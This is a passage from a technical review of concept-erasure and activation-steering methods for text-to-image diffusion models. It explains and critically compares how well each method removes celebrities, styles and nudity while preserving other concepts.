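Gandikota and colleagues tested erasure on objects and artistic styles, not on people. They erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with an empty preserve list. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, compared with 78.2% before the edit. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8% of pictures, slightly more than before. ESD-u did worse on both measures. Objects such as a church and a French horn have little in common, so this was an easy test of whether erasing one concept damages others. Erasing one actor while preserving another of the same age and sex would be a harder test.

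The artistic styles show where the formula reaches its limit. Out of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved all the rest:

| Artists erased | FID on everyday captions (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 |

Up to 100 erasures, pictures of everyday scenes remain about as good as before. At 500 the model is badly damaged.

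Lu and colleagues reported a far worse result for UCE, with an FID of 77.72 after erasing only 100 styles. A likely reason is that they preserved only 100 artists, whereas Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 while erasing 100. Gandikota and colleagues also found that they had to preserve at least 500 artists to keep the remaining styles nearly unchanged, even when they erased only ten.

The same problem appeared when Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase celebrities while protecting 100 others. It suppressed the targets well, but the detector's accuracy on retained people fell quickly once they erased more than ten, and the quality of everyday pictures declined too. A company with hundreds of requests would therefore need a long list of people to protect and have to decide who belongs on it.

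### Cleaning the words around a name

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to erase 100 people without the damage they saw from UCE. It uses the same kind of formula twice, with a short round of training in between.

The first formula removes the traces of a name that remain in the embeddings of the surrounding words. For the prompt "Bill Clinton in an official photo", Lu and colleagues compare each of the other words with the same word in a prompt about the anchor, "a person in an official photo". If $e_i^f$ is the word's embedding beside the name and $e_i^g$ its embedding beside the anchor, the new key matrix $W_k'$ minimises

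$$\sum_{i} \lVert W_k' e_i^f - W_k e_i^g \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{p} \lVert W_k' e_p - W_k e_p \rVert^2$$

where the embeddings $e_p$ come from material to preserve. The value matrix gets the same treatment. Apart from the weight $\lambda_1$, this is UCE's problem again, and it has the same solution. The difference lies in what goes into it. UCE redirects the name, while this step redirects only the words around the name and does not set a new output for the name itself. Lu and colleagues chose this to protect other people who share part of it.

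The material to preserve includes captions of everyday photographs and, when celebrities are erased, the names of the people to keep. Lu and colleagues gave these names a weight of 0.8 when they erased one person and 20 when they erased 100.

### Suppressing attention where the person appears

The name still has its own influence, which MACE reduces with training. For each target the original model generates eight pictures, and a program called Grounded-SAM marks the region that the person occupies. The software adds noise to a picture, runs it through the network and computes

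$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \lVert A^{i}_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2$$

Here $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention from the picture's patches to token $i$ of the name in layer $l$ at noise level $t$, and $M$ is the mask, which is 1 inside the person's region and 0 outside. Training reduces this sum. Forget-Me-Not reduces attention to the name over the whole picture, while MACE reduces it only where the person appears.

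Lu and colleagues train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict the change to a matrix to the product of two thin matrices, in this case a single column and a single row. For a matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns, such an adapter has 320 + 768 = 1,088 independent numbers, compared with 245,760 for a full update. Each person gets a separate set of adapters, trained for 50 steps.

The choice of noise levels matters too. To leave the vague early outline of a face alone, Lu and colleagues pick the noise level for each training step from the distribution

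$$\xi(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\big(\sigma(\gamma(t - 200)) - \sigma(\gamma(t - 400))\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.05$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Levels run from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for pure noise. Level 300 is about 150 times as likely as level 100, and levels above 500 hardly ever occur. Training thus concentrates on the stage at which a vague man named Bill turns into Bill Clinton. Lu and colleagues say this helps most with long lists of overlapping names and only a little otherwise.

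### Merging a hundred edits

After this training, the developer has 100 sets of adapters, each of which suppresses one person. Adding them up as a weighted average makes them interfere with one another. Lu and colleagues instead look for one matrix that reproduces what each adapter does to its own target:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} \sum_{j} \lVert W_k^* e_j^f - (W_k' + \Delta W_{k,i})\,e_j^f \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{p} \lVert W_k^* e_p - W_k e_p \rVert^2$$

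The merged matrix $W_k^*$ should give the same output as the cleaned matrix plus person $i$'s adapter, $\Delta W_{k,i}$, for the embeddings linked to that person, and the original output for the material to preserve. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution. The result is an ordinary set of key and value matrices, so someone who downloads the model can't simply detach the adapters.

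In their test on 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities, Lu and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes:

| Version | Erased people still recognised | Retained people recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79% |
| Cleaning the surrounding words only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72% |
| Cleaning, plus adapters merged by averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66% |
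| Cleaning, plus adapters merged by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21% |
| Full method, with selected noise levels | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78% |

When only the surrounding words are cleaned, the detector still finds two thirds of the targets. Averaging the adapters erases nearly every target but also most of the people the model should keep. Merging them by formula instead nearly doubles the accuracy on retained people but weakens erasure. Choosing which noise levels to train on then improves both erasure and retention by a wide margin, so that choice seems to matter as much as the merging formula.

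Under the full method, the retained group still loses about a tenth of its recognisable pictures. Lu and colleagues had entered these people's names into the formula for protection, so the 84.56% applies only to people on the preserve list. Someone the developer forgot to list might fare worse.

The test also used each celebrity's usual name. Lu and colleagues tried synonyms only for objects, such as "aircraft" for an airplane, because alternative names for celebrities are less clear-cut. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 10.53% of pictures made from synonyms after MACE and in 23.18% after UCE, averaged over ten kinds of object. There is no comparable figure for a celebrity's nickname or a description such as "the 42nd president".

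MACE's performance also declines as the number of erased people rises from 10 to 100, which Lu and colleagues say could be an obstacle to erasing thousands. Each additional person requires pictures, a mask and training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says MACE requires a lot of computation and is unsuitable for autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. UCE, by contrast, works on any model with linear cross-attention matrices.

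### Embeddings that bring the target back

An edited matrix can still give the old output if it receives a different input. In the two-dimensional example, the target's name originally gave the output (1, 0). After the edit it no longer does, but the embedding (9.5, −8.5) gives (1, 0), since 0.32 × 9.5 − 0.24 × 8.5 = 1 and 0.68 × 9.5 − 0.76 × 8.5 = 0. Perhaps no ordinary word has an embedding this extreme, but a user with a copy of the model can feed it in directly.

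Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this weakness into a method, RECE. It first applies UCE and then calculates the embedding $c'$ that comes closest to reviving the target in all the edited matrices at once:

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{new\,T} W_i^{new}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\,T} W_i^{old}\Big)\,c$$

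UCE's formula then erases $c'$ as if it were another name, and the procedure repeats. The $\lambda$ term keeps the norm of $c'$ small, because erasing an embedding with a large norm changes the matrices a great deal. Without this term, the model soon drew unrelated things poorly.

The whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3,720 for ESD. It changes 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters. Gong and colleagues tested it on nudity, styles and objects, but not on real people.

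RECE clearly improved on UCE at removing nudity. Across 4,703 risky prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Three rounds were enough, because by then the calculated embeddings no longer produced nudity and erasing more of them would only have damaged the model.

Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. An attack that needs no access to the edited model succeeded in 33.10% of cases against UCE and 13.38% against RECE. Two attacks that use the model's own parameters succeeded about 80% of the time against UCE and about 65% against RECE, so erasing a few revived embeddings evidently leaves others that can bring back the erased concept.

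RECE was less thorough at removing male nudity. Gong and colleagues traced this to the word "nudity", because almost all of the 60 pictures that the original model produced from that prompt showed women. An edit aimed at a word therefore works best on whatever the model usually draws for it. The name of an actor with a long career may similarly stand mainly for their best-known look, so an edit might be weaker for pictures of them as a child or in old age.

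### Holding neighbours exactly in place

UCE balances preserving a neighbour against other goals, so the neighbour's output can still change somewhat. *SPEED* (2025) makes preservation a strict condition. It restricts the change to the matrix, $\Delta W$, to the null space of the retained embeddings (the directions perpendicular to all of them). For every retained embedding $c_j$, $\Delta W c_j$ is then zero, so the matrix's output for $c_j$ stays exactly the same.

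In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developer retains only the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6). The one perpendicular direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the matrix that uses it to send the target to the anchor is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.33 \\ 1 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

The target now gives (0, 1), as intended, and the neighbour still gives (0.8, 0.6). UCE's formula achieved neither. But the anchor, which was not protected, changes from (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), so a prompt for "a person" would now produce someone who looks like the target. If the developer retained the anchor as well, no perpendicular direction would be left and the edit could change nothing.

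A real embedding space has more dimensions, but each independent name on the retain list uses one up. Retained names that are more similar to the target also require larger changes to the matrix. If the neighbour's cosine similarity to the target were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the change would have to be more than four times as large.

The celebrity experiments in *SPEED* use the same list of 100 names to erase as Lu and colleagues, with "person" as the anchor. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the first ten names from that list but uses "celebrity" as the anchor. The choice of anchor could affect the scores, because a model drawing "a celebrity" may produce another famous face, while "a person" would produce a stranger's.

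Novello and Tonello compared SPEED with other formulas on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, though only for artistic styles and nudity. A classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 92% of pictures after SPEED was used to erase it, while strict preservation kept recognition of five other styles at 94% or higher. SPEED also changes only the value matrices, so the keys for the name stay the same.

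### Descriptions that avoid the name

All of these formulas start from a name, and a user can describe a person without one. Carter (2025), in *ACE*, tries to cover such descriptions. ACE, short for Attentional Concept Erasure, first calculates a gate, a list of numbers that weakens selected parts of the target's keys and values:

$$k_j' = (1 - m_j\,g) \odot k_j, \qquad v_j' = (1 - m_j\,g) \odot v_j$$

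Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to the target and 0 otherwise, and $g$ sets how much of each component to remove. If a key has the components (0.6, 0.4) and $g$ is (1, 0.25), the gated key is (0, 0.3). A language model then writes descriptions that imply the target without naming it, and 100 to 200 steps of fine-tuning adjust the gates until these descriptions no longer produce the target either.

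Carter reports that a face recogniser identified erased celebrities in 0.5% of pictures after ten erasures and 1.2% after 100. For 100 people, the rate was 15% with the gates alone and 8% with fine-tuning but without the indirect descriptions. If these numbers are right, the gates prevent most of the recognisable depictions, and fine-tuning then removes most of the rest. Carter also tried fine-tuning the whole denoising network without the gates, but the model broke down after five targets.

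Carter's results need independent confirmation, however. Carter's discussion doesn't report accuracy for the people the model was supposed to keep, and without it, a low score on erased people means little. When Lu and colleagues trained only the values, for example, the targets almost disappeared, but so did most other faces. The FID and CLIP score that Carter lists for the unedited model, 13.52 and 30.39, are also identical to those that Lu and colleagues published for a model edited with Forget-Me-Not. Carter also describes UCE as an edit to the text encoder, which it isn't.

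The gate also has a practical drawback. It depends on which tokens in a prompt belong to the target, so the software has to apply it separately to each prompt. Carter mentions that an operator could switch it on and off, and presumably anyone who downloads the model could too.

### Sparse edits for larger models

With SPACE, Novello and Tonello try to make UCE effective on larger models such as Stable Diffusion XL. They think that it spreads tiny changes over the whole of the larger matrices, so they add a penalty to its objective that pushes as many entries as possible to exactly zero:

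$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}_{UCE}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

The absolute values make a one-step solution impossible, so SPACE repeats a short calculation up to 1,000 times. Each round moves the matrix towards a better solution of UCE's problem and then pulls every entry towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, an entry of 0.35 becomes 0.25, and an entry of 0.04 becomes 0. The procedure takes less than two minutes on Stable Diffusion XL and leaves 80% to 90% of the key and value parameters at zero, so the edited matrices need about 70% less storage.

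When Novello and Tonello increased UCE's weight on erasure, the pictures deteriorated before Van Gogh's style disappeared. Running SPACE without the penalty produced roughly the same pictures as UCE, so SPACE's improvement comes from the zeros the penalty creates, not from the repetition.

The penalty applies to the whole matrix, however, and not just to the change. It therefore also removes parameters that other names depend on, as the tests on styles show. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised each style after the erasure of Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL:

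| | Original model | UCE | SPEED | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | 100% | 86% | 92% | 72% |
| Monet | 100% | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| Picasso | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% |
| Warhol | 98% | 96% | 96% | 74% |

Novello and Tonello consider SPACE the best compromise between erasure and preservation. It erases Van Gogh's style more thoroughly than the other two methods do, but it damages Picasso's style, which was not the target, even more than Van Gogh's. The same result with faces would mean erasing people who had never asked for it.

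Novello and Tonello say that sparsity isn't strictly necessary for erasing specific celebrities, and suggest this is because a face occupies a limited part of the picture, while a style affects all of it. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures from Juggernaut-XL, a model in the same size class as Stable Diffusion XL, from which they erased six celebrities, including Johnny Depp and Ariana Grande, with both UCE and SPACE. They published no recognition scores for these people or for the celebrities they meant to keep.

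## Subtracting a person's direction during generation

Activation steering relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction among the vectors a model computes while generating an image. The vectors for pictures of Bruce Lee would then differ from those for similar pictures of other men by roughly the same shift each time, so software could find that shift once and subtract it whenever the model generates a new picture.

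### Finding a direction and subtracting it

The usual way to find the direction is the difference in means, as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues explain in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). A developer runs the model on prompts with the target and on similar prompts without it, records the vectors inside a layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j$$

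Here the vectors $a_i$ come from prompts with the target and the vectors $b_j$ from prompts without it. It is convenient to rescale $s$ to length 1. During generation, the software can subtract a fixed amount of $s$ from every vector $c$:

$$c' = c - \alpha s$$

Or it can first measure how far $c$ extends in the direction of $s$, which is the dot product $s^{T}c$, and subtract in proportion:

$$c' = c - \beta\,(s^{T}c)\,s$$

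With $\beta = 1$ this removes exactly the component of $c$ that lies along $s$.

For example, suppose the average is (4, 5) with the target and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $s$ is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens to the vectors of three patches of a picture:

| Patch | Component along $s$ | After subtracting a fixed 2 | After subtracting the component |
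|---|---|---|---|
| Faint likeness, (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Strong likeness, (5, 5) | 7 | (3.8, 3.4) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| No likeness, (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−0.4, −2.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Subtracting the fixed amount works only for the faint likeness. It leaves most of the strong likeness in place and distorts a patch unrelated to the target. Subtracting the measured component removes both likenesses and leaves the unrelated patch unchanged.

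*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy and checking how pictures of Mickey Mouse changed. FID here compares Mickey's pictures before and after the intervention, so a lower number means less change. On the CLIP scale used here, the original model scores 78.5.

| | Snoopy's CLIP score (lower is better) | Mickey's FID (lower is better) |
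|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5 | – |
| Fixed amount, $\alpha = 1$ | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Fixed amount, $\alpha = 2$ | 72.7 | 141.1 |
| Measured component, $\beta = 2$ | 45.8 | 93.0 |

Doubling the fixed amount barely weakened Snoopy but nearly tripled the change to Mickey. Subtracting the measured component weakened Snoopy far more, though it still changed Mickey a good deal.

Measuring the component does not help if the direction describes the target poorly. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that a difference in means reduces two sets of vectors to a single vector. If the vectors with the target form two clusters, their average lies between the clusters and may not correspond to anything the model draws. This might happen with an actor who looks very different in early and late films, though none of these experiments tested such a case.

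### Acting only where the target appears

Gaintseva and colleagues presented CASteer (Cross-Attention Steering) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It steers the output of each cross-attention layer, which is the mixture of values that a patch receives from all the words in the prompt. To find a direction for Snoopy, they generated 50 pairs of pictures from prompts such as "junco" (a small bird) and "junco, with Snoopy", using the same starting noise for both pictures in a pair. They averaged the outputs over all patches and pairs, separately for each layer and each denoising step, so the direction can change as the picture takes shape.

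The method locates the target by measuring the component in each patch, so it needs no mask. In a picture of Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues found high components in the patches that formed the character. The components were low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

Gaintseva and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which subtracts twice the component and reverses it instead of removing it. In the example above, (2, 1) becomes (−0.4, −2.2). Both vectors have a length of about 2.24, whereas subtracting the component once would leave a vector of length 1. They chose 2 because it keeps the length, and with it the relative strength of everything else in the vector.

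Reversal can also backfire. A patch that starts at (−0.4, −2.2) would turn into (2, 1) and gain some of the target. CASteer therefore has an optional clipping rule, which changes a patch only if its component is positive:

$$c' = c - \max(\beta\,s^{T}c,\;0)\,s$$

The right strength also depends on the model. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from nudity without clipping, FID on everyday captions rose from 13.28 at $\beta = 2$ to 51.05 at $\beta = 4$. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, FID hardly changed.

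Because CASteer acts on the picture as it forms, it can respond to a person the prompt doesn't name. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to erase Robert Downey Jr. and then asked for "A picture of Iron Man actor". This is their only test on a named real person, and the evidence is weak because they published eight sample pictures and no recognition scores. They have better evidence for Mickey, from evaluators who compared CASteer with SPM, a rival method that trains small adapters, on pictures made from indirect prompts such as "A mouse from Disneyland". The evaluators judged that CASteer had removed more of Mickey in 156 of 185 comparisons. They preferred SPM in four and saw no trace of Mickey from either method in the other 25.

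The side effects are harder to dismiss, since erasing Snoopy changed even pictures of a "legislator", with an FID of 40.9, or 37.1 with clipping. On Stable Diffusion XL, Gaintseva and colleagues removed anger from a portrait of a man and found that steering most of the layers could make him look like a different person. Steering only the last few layers preserved more of the portrait, but this doesn't work for every target. When they restricted CASteer to the last 36 layers, it still removed Van Gogh's style but left much more of Snoopy. A person's face has a definite shape, so in this respect it is probably more like Snoopy than like a style.

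### Projecting the value of each word

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, intervene a step earlier, on the values that the words contribute. Their method, the Adaptive Value Decomposer or AdaVD, needs no sample pictures. It runs the target's name through the text encoder, takes the embedding of the last token ("gogh" for Van Gogh), and multiplies it by each layer's value matrix to get a target value $v_t$. For every later prompt, the software compares the value $v$ of each token with $v_t$ and changes it to

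$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{v_t^{T}v}{v_t^{T}v_t}\,v_t$$

The fraction measures the component, as in CASteer, with a division because $v_t$ need not have length 1. The new part is $\delta$, a gate that depends on the cosine similarity between the two values:

$$\delta = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-100\,(\cos(v_t,\,v) - 0.93)}}$$

At a similarity of 0.90, the gate is about 0.1 and the value barely changes. At 0.93 the gate is 1, which removes the component, and at 0.96 it is 1.9, which nearly reverses it. Snoopy and Mickey have a similarity of 0.65, so the gate barely affects Mickey. This probably explains most of AdaVD's precision. When Wang and colleagues erased Snoopy, they measured an FID of 5.72 for Mickey and 6.07 for a legislator, far below the figures for CASteer in a similar test.

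Such a high threshold may miss prompts that describe a person without naming them. The words "Iron Man actor" might each have a similarity to "Downey" well below 0.93, in which case the gate would stay nearly closed and the image would still show his face. Wang and colleagues show pictures in which AdaVD removes rain and fog that the prompt only implies, but they publish no such test for a person.

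To erase several people, AdaVD removes the part of each value that lies in the space spanned by all the target values. Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 40 concepts. Preparing to erase ten concepts took 4 seconds, while MACE, Lu and colleagues' method, took 535 seconds for preparation and training.

AdaVD is slower during generation, however, because it repeats the calculation for every picture. Each picture took 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with MACE. At those speeds, MACE takes less time overall after about 590 pictures. AdaVD therefore suits an urgent request better than a permanent list of blocked people on a busy service.

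### Taking out what the target shares with others

A direction for one person also contains features that other faces share, so subtracting all of it can damage those faces. Two methods from 2026 adjust the direction, using examples of what the model should keep.

*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on CASteer and shows that an unadjusted direction can separate similar targets badly. When the researchers steered against the video-game character Sonic while trying to keep Snoopy, the default rule acted on 65% of the vectors from Snoopy's pictures and missed 21% of those from Sonic's.

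Their method calculates a direction for each concept to keep, in the same way as for the target. It then splits the target's direction $s$ into a part $s_{R}$ that lies in the space spanned by the retained directions and a part that doesn't. The adjusted direction is

$$d = \frac{s - (1 - o)\,s_{R}}{\lVert s - (1 - o)\,s_{R} \rVert}, \qquad o = \lVert s_{R} \rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the overlap, from 0 to 1. CASteer's clipped rule then uses $d$ in place of $s$.

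Suppose the only retained direction is (1, 0). A target at (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.36, so the formula removes 64% of the shared part, and after rescaling the direction becomes (0.26, 0.97). A target at (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.64, so the formula removes only 36% and the direction becomes (0.65, 0.76). RASteer therefore removes the smallest fraction of the shared part when the target and the retained concepts are most alike. Wu and colleagues designed it this way because removing the whole shared part can leave too little of the direction to erase the target. If the target is a celebrity, a close lookalike would get the least protection, despite being the person most at risk of being erased too.

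In tests on characters, CLIP still recognised Snoopy in 25.4% of pictures after erasure without the adjustment, compared with 10.8% with it. The adjustment also improved Mickey's FID from 171 to 82. Better separation can improve erasure because the software then acts on the right patches.

The case for removing only some of the shared part is less clear. When Wu and colleagues removed all of it, CLIP recognised Snoopy slightly more often (12.1%) but Van Gogh's style much less often (11.2% instead of 32.9%). By CLIP score, however, the Van Gogh pictures were closer to his style than with partial removal. RASteer's published tests cover characters, styles and nudity but no real people.

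### Weighting by what the retained faces have in common

CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, does for AdaVD roughly what RASteer does for CASteer, and its tests include celebrities. Its full name is Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure. For each target it records the values of a few retained concepts, six by default, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then replaces the target value $t$ with

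$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

where $M$ is the number of retained concepts, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The matrix in brackets records how strongly the retained values extend along each direction. Its inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that lie where those values are large and enlarges the rest. The update then has the same form as AdaVD's:

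$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d^{T}v}{d^{T}d}\,d$$

The gate $\delta$ still depends on the similarity to the original target value.

Consider a target at (1, 1), a neighbour at (1, 0), and retained faces that vary by 4 along the first axis and by 0.25 along the second. If $\gamma$ is negligible, $d$ is (1/4, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4), which points almost entirely along the second axis. With the gate at 1 the two methods give:

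| | Before | Plain projection | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.93, −0.06) |
| Neighbour | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.996, −0.06) |

Plain projection removes the target completely, but it also halves the neighbour's first coordinate and adds a second. CARE barely changes the neighbour. It keeps most of the target's first coordinate, which the target shares with the retained faces, and removes what distinguished it from them, so the target and the neighbour end up nearly identical. In a real model, the remaining vector might produce an unspecified face, or one that slightly resembles the people on the retained list.

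AdaVD's gate would have protected this neighbour anyway, since its similarity to the target is only 0.71. CARE's direction matters for the words closest to the target's name, which pass the gate fully or partly.

### The Bruce Lee test

The clearest test on real people erases Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checks the effect on four other celebrities. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* takes the results for the older methods from Wang and colleagues and adds its own for CARE. The negative prompt, a simple method in the table, puts the target's name where guidance normally uses a blank prompt, so guidance pushes every picture away from the name. The original model's CLIP score for Bruce Lee is 30.77.

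| Method | Bruce Lee's CLIP score | Marilyn Monroe's FID | Melania Trump's FID | Anne Hathaway's FID | Tom Cruise's FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 24.70 | 102.67 | 82.13 | 89.60 | 89.92 |
| MACE | 25.04 | 74.80 | 68.83 | 75.05 | 71.20 |
| AdaVD | 20.67 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 18.42 | 3.29 | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.89 |

CARE has the lowest number in every column. The biggest improvement over AdaVD is for Tom Cruise.

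CARE's advantage over AdaVD seems to hold up in a smaller experiment with 15 prompt templates, in which CARE's developers ran both methods themselves. CARE scored 17.19 for Bruce Lee and 6.53 for Cruise, against 18.95 and 11.72 for AdaVD (lower is better), so its advantage was smaller for Bruce Lee.

The gap between AdaVD and MACE is harder to interpret. FID in this test measures how much the pictures differ from the original model's, so a different but equally good portrait of Tom Cruise still raises the score. MACE changes the weights for every prompt, so it will usually draw a somewhat different picture, while AdaVD's closed gate leaves the original almost untouched. MACE's FID of 71.20 therefore does not show that Cruise became unrecognisable, although his pictures did fit their prompts less well, with his CLIP score falling from 31.12 to 28.13.

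The CLIP scores also don't prove that Bruce Lee's face is gone, because a score of 18.42 instead of 20.67 might mean either that the face is less recognisable or that the picture fits the prompt less well in other ways. The published results include no tests with a face recogniser or celebrity detector.

Results for other targets were less one-sided. Erasing Melania Trump with CARE gave a CLIP score of 21.90, better than AdaVD's 23.28 but worse than MACE's 20.71, and it changed Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did. When CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score dropped from 27.30 to 22.74, even though his FID of only 7.42 indicates that his pictures hardly changed. Such pictures should fit their prompts about as well as before, and SpongeBob's score was 27.24 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, so the 22.74 may be a mistake.

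CARE also needs careful settings. A large $\gamma$ makes it behave like AdaVD, while a small one gives more protection to the retained concepts. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* describes this as a continuous trade-off, but the measurements for Bruce Lee look more like a switch:

| $\gamma$ | Bruce Lee's CLIP score | Tom Cruise's FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
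| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |

At a setting of 0.10, the method hardly erases him, and at 0.20 it erases him as well as at any higher setting. The default of 0.20 is the best value in the table, but it may be close to the point where erasure fails. A developer would need to check each new person separately.

The choice of people to retain also affects the results. With a list unconnected to the test, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 17.19 and Cruise's FID was 6.53. With a list of concepts related to the target, these rose to 22.88 and 9.98, both worse. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* attributes this to the list being so close to the target that it protects the target too. That explains the weaker erasure but not the extra change to Cruise. A developer therefore can't simply add a target's closest lookalikes to the list and expect them to be preserved.

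### Who controls the software

A company that runs the generator on its own servers can decide for each request whether to steer. It could suppress an actor by default and switch the suppression off for a film studio with a licence, or for satire, which the proposed Danish ban would allow. If the actor later gives permission, the company deletes one small file. Wu and colleagues list this flexibility as a main advantage over weight edits, which are hard to switch or undo. Adding a name is also quick. Gaintseva and colleagues needed about seven minutes to calculate a direction for Stable Diffusion XL from 50 pairs of prompts.

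Anyone who has the weights can restore the model's original behaviour by running it without the steering code. This takes no skill, special prompt or further training. For a published model, the scores in the tables therefore apply only when users leave steering on.

CASteer offers a partial way around this. In Stable Diffusion XL, each cross-attention layer ends by multiplying its result by a matrix $W$, so a developer can build the subtraction into that matrix:

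$$W' = (I - s s^{T})\,W$$

Steering is now a weight edit, so the model removes the component along $s$ without any extra code. This works only if each layer uses a single direction for all denoising steps. Gaintseva and colleagues get that direction from a distilled model, which is trained to generate an image in very few steps. Merging also rules out the clipping rule, because a matrix can't treat positive and negative components differently. AdaVD, CARE and RASteer all depend on a gate or a clipping rule, so a developer can't merge them into the weights.

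Merging protects a model only if its original weights stay private, and anyone can still download the unedited Stable Diffusion XL. Whether a user can undo the edit also depends on its strength, $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, the merged matrix is $(I - 2ss^{T})W$, so a user who knew $s$ could restore $W$ exactly by multiplying by $I - 2ss^{T}$ again. At $\beta = 1$, the merged matrix no longer contains the component of $W$ along $s$, so the user would have to get it from somewhere else.

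The directions may need protection. When Gaintseva and colleagues gave a model only the steering vectors for Snoopy, it drew a boy with Snoopy. They warn that adding a celebrity's direction instead of subtracting it could help someone make deepfakes. A host that stores directions for people who asked not to appear would have good reason to keep them off the public internet.

CASteer also depends on separate cross-attention layers, and its developers have not tested it on models without them. Newer generators that process text and image together need other methods, such as SHIFT. Even in models with cross-attention, a difference in means can mix a person's identity with whatever else the chosen pictures have in common. This is one reason some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for more specific directions.

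## Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some features match recognisable concepts, so a developer can weaken those tied to one person and leave the rest unchanged.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The developer runs the generator on many prompts, records the vectors at one point inside it and trains the autoencoder to copy them. An encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of activations $z$, one for each feature, and a decoder adds the features together again:

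$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's vector, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A smaller second loss term brings features that have stopped activating back into use.

Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder scores each one by its dot product with the input. An input of (4, 3) gives scores of 4, 3 and 5. With $k = 1$, only the highest-scoring feature, (0.8, 0.6), stays active, and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) reproduces the input exactly. Because few features can be active at once, training favours a separate feature for any direction that recurs often, which may include a direction that represents a particular person.

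In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The autoencoder has 524,288 features, of which at most 64 are active for any token. The training texts included the names of 200 celebrities, and training took 56 minutes on an H100 processor.

### Finding the features that belong to a person

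The autoencoder learns its features without concept labels, so the developer has to work out afterwards which ones belong to the target. Tian and colleagues run the name through the encoder and list its strongest features. They then remove every feature that also appears on the lists for 100 other celebrities and 1,000 everyday captions. Real features rarely have such clear meanings, but if "Barack Obama" activated features for man, politician and Obama, and "Joe Biden" also activated those for man and politician, only the Obama feature would be left to suppress.

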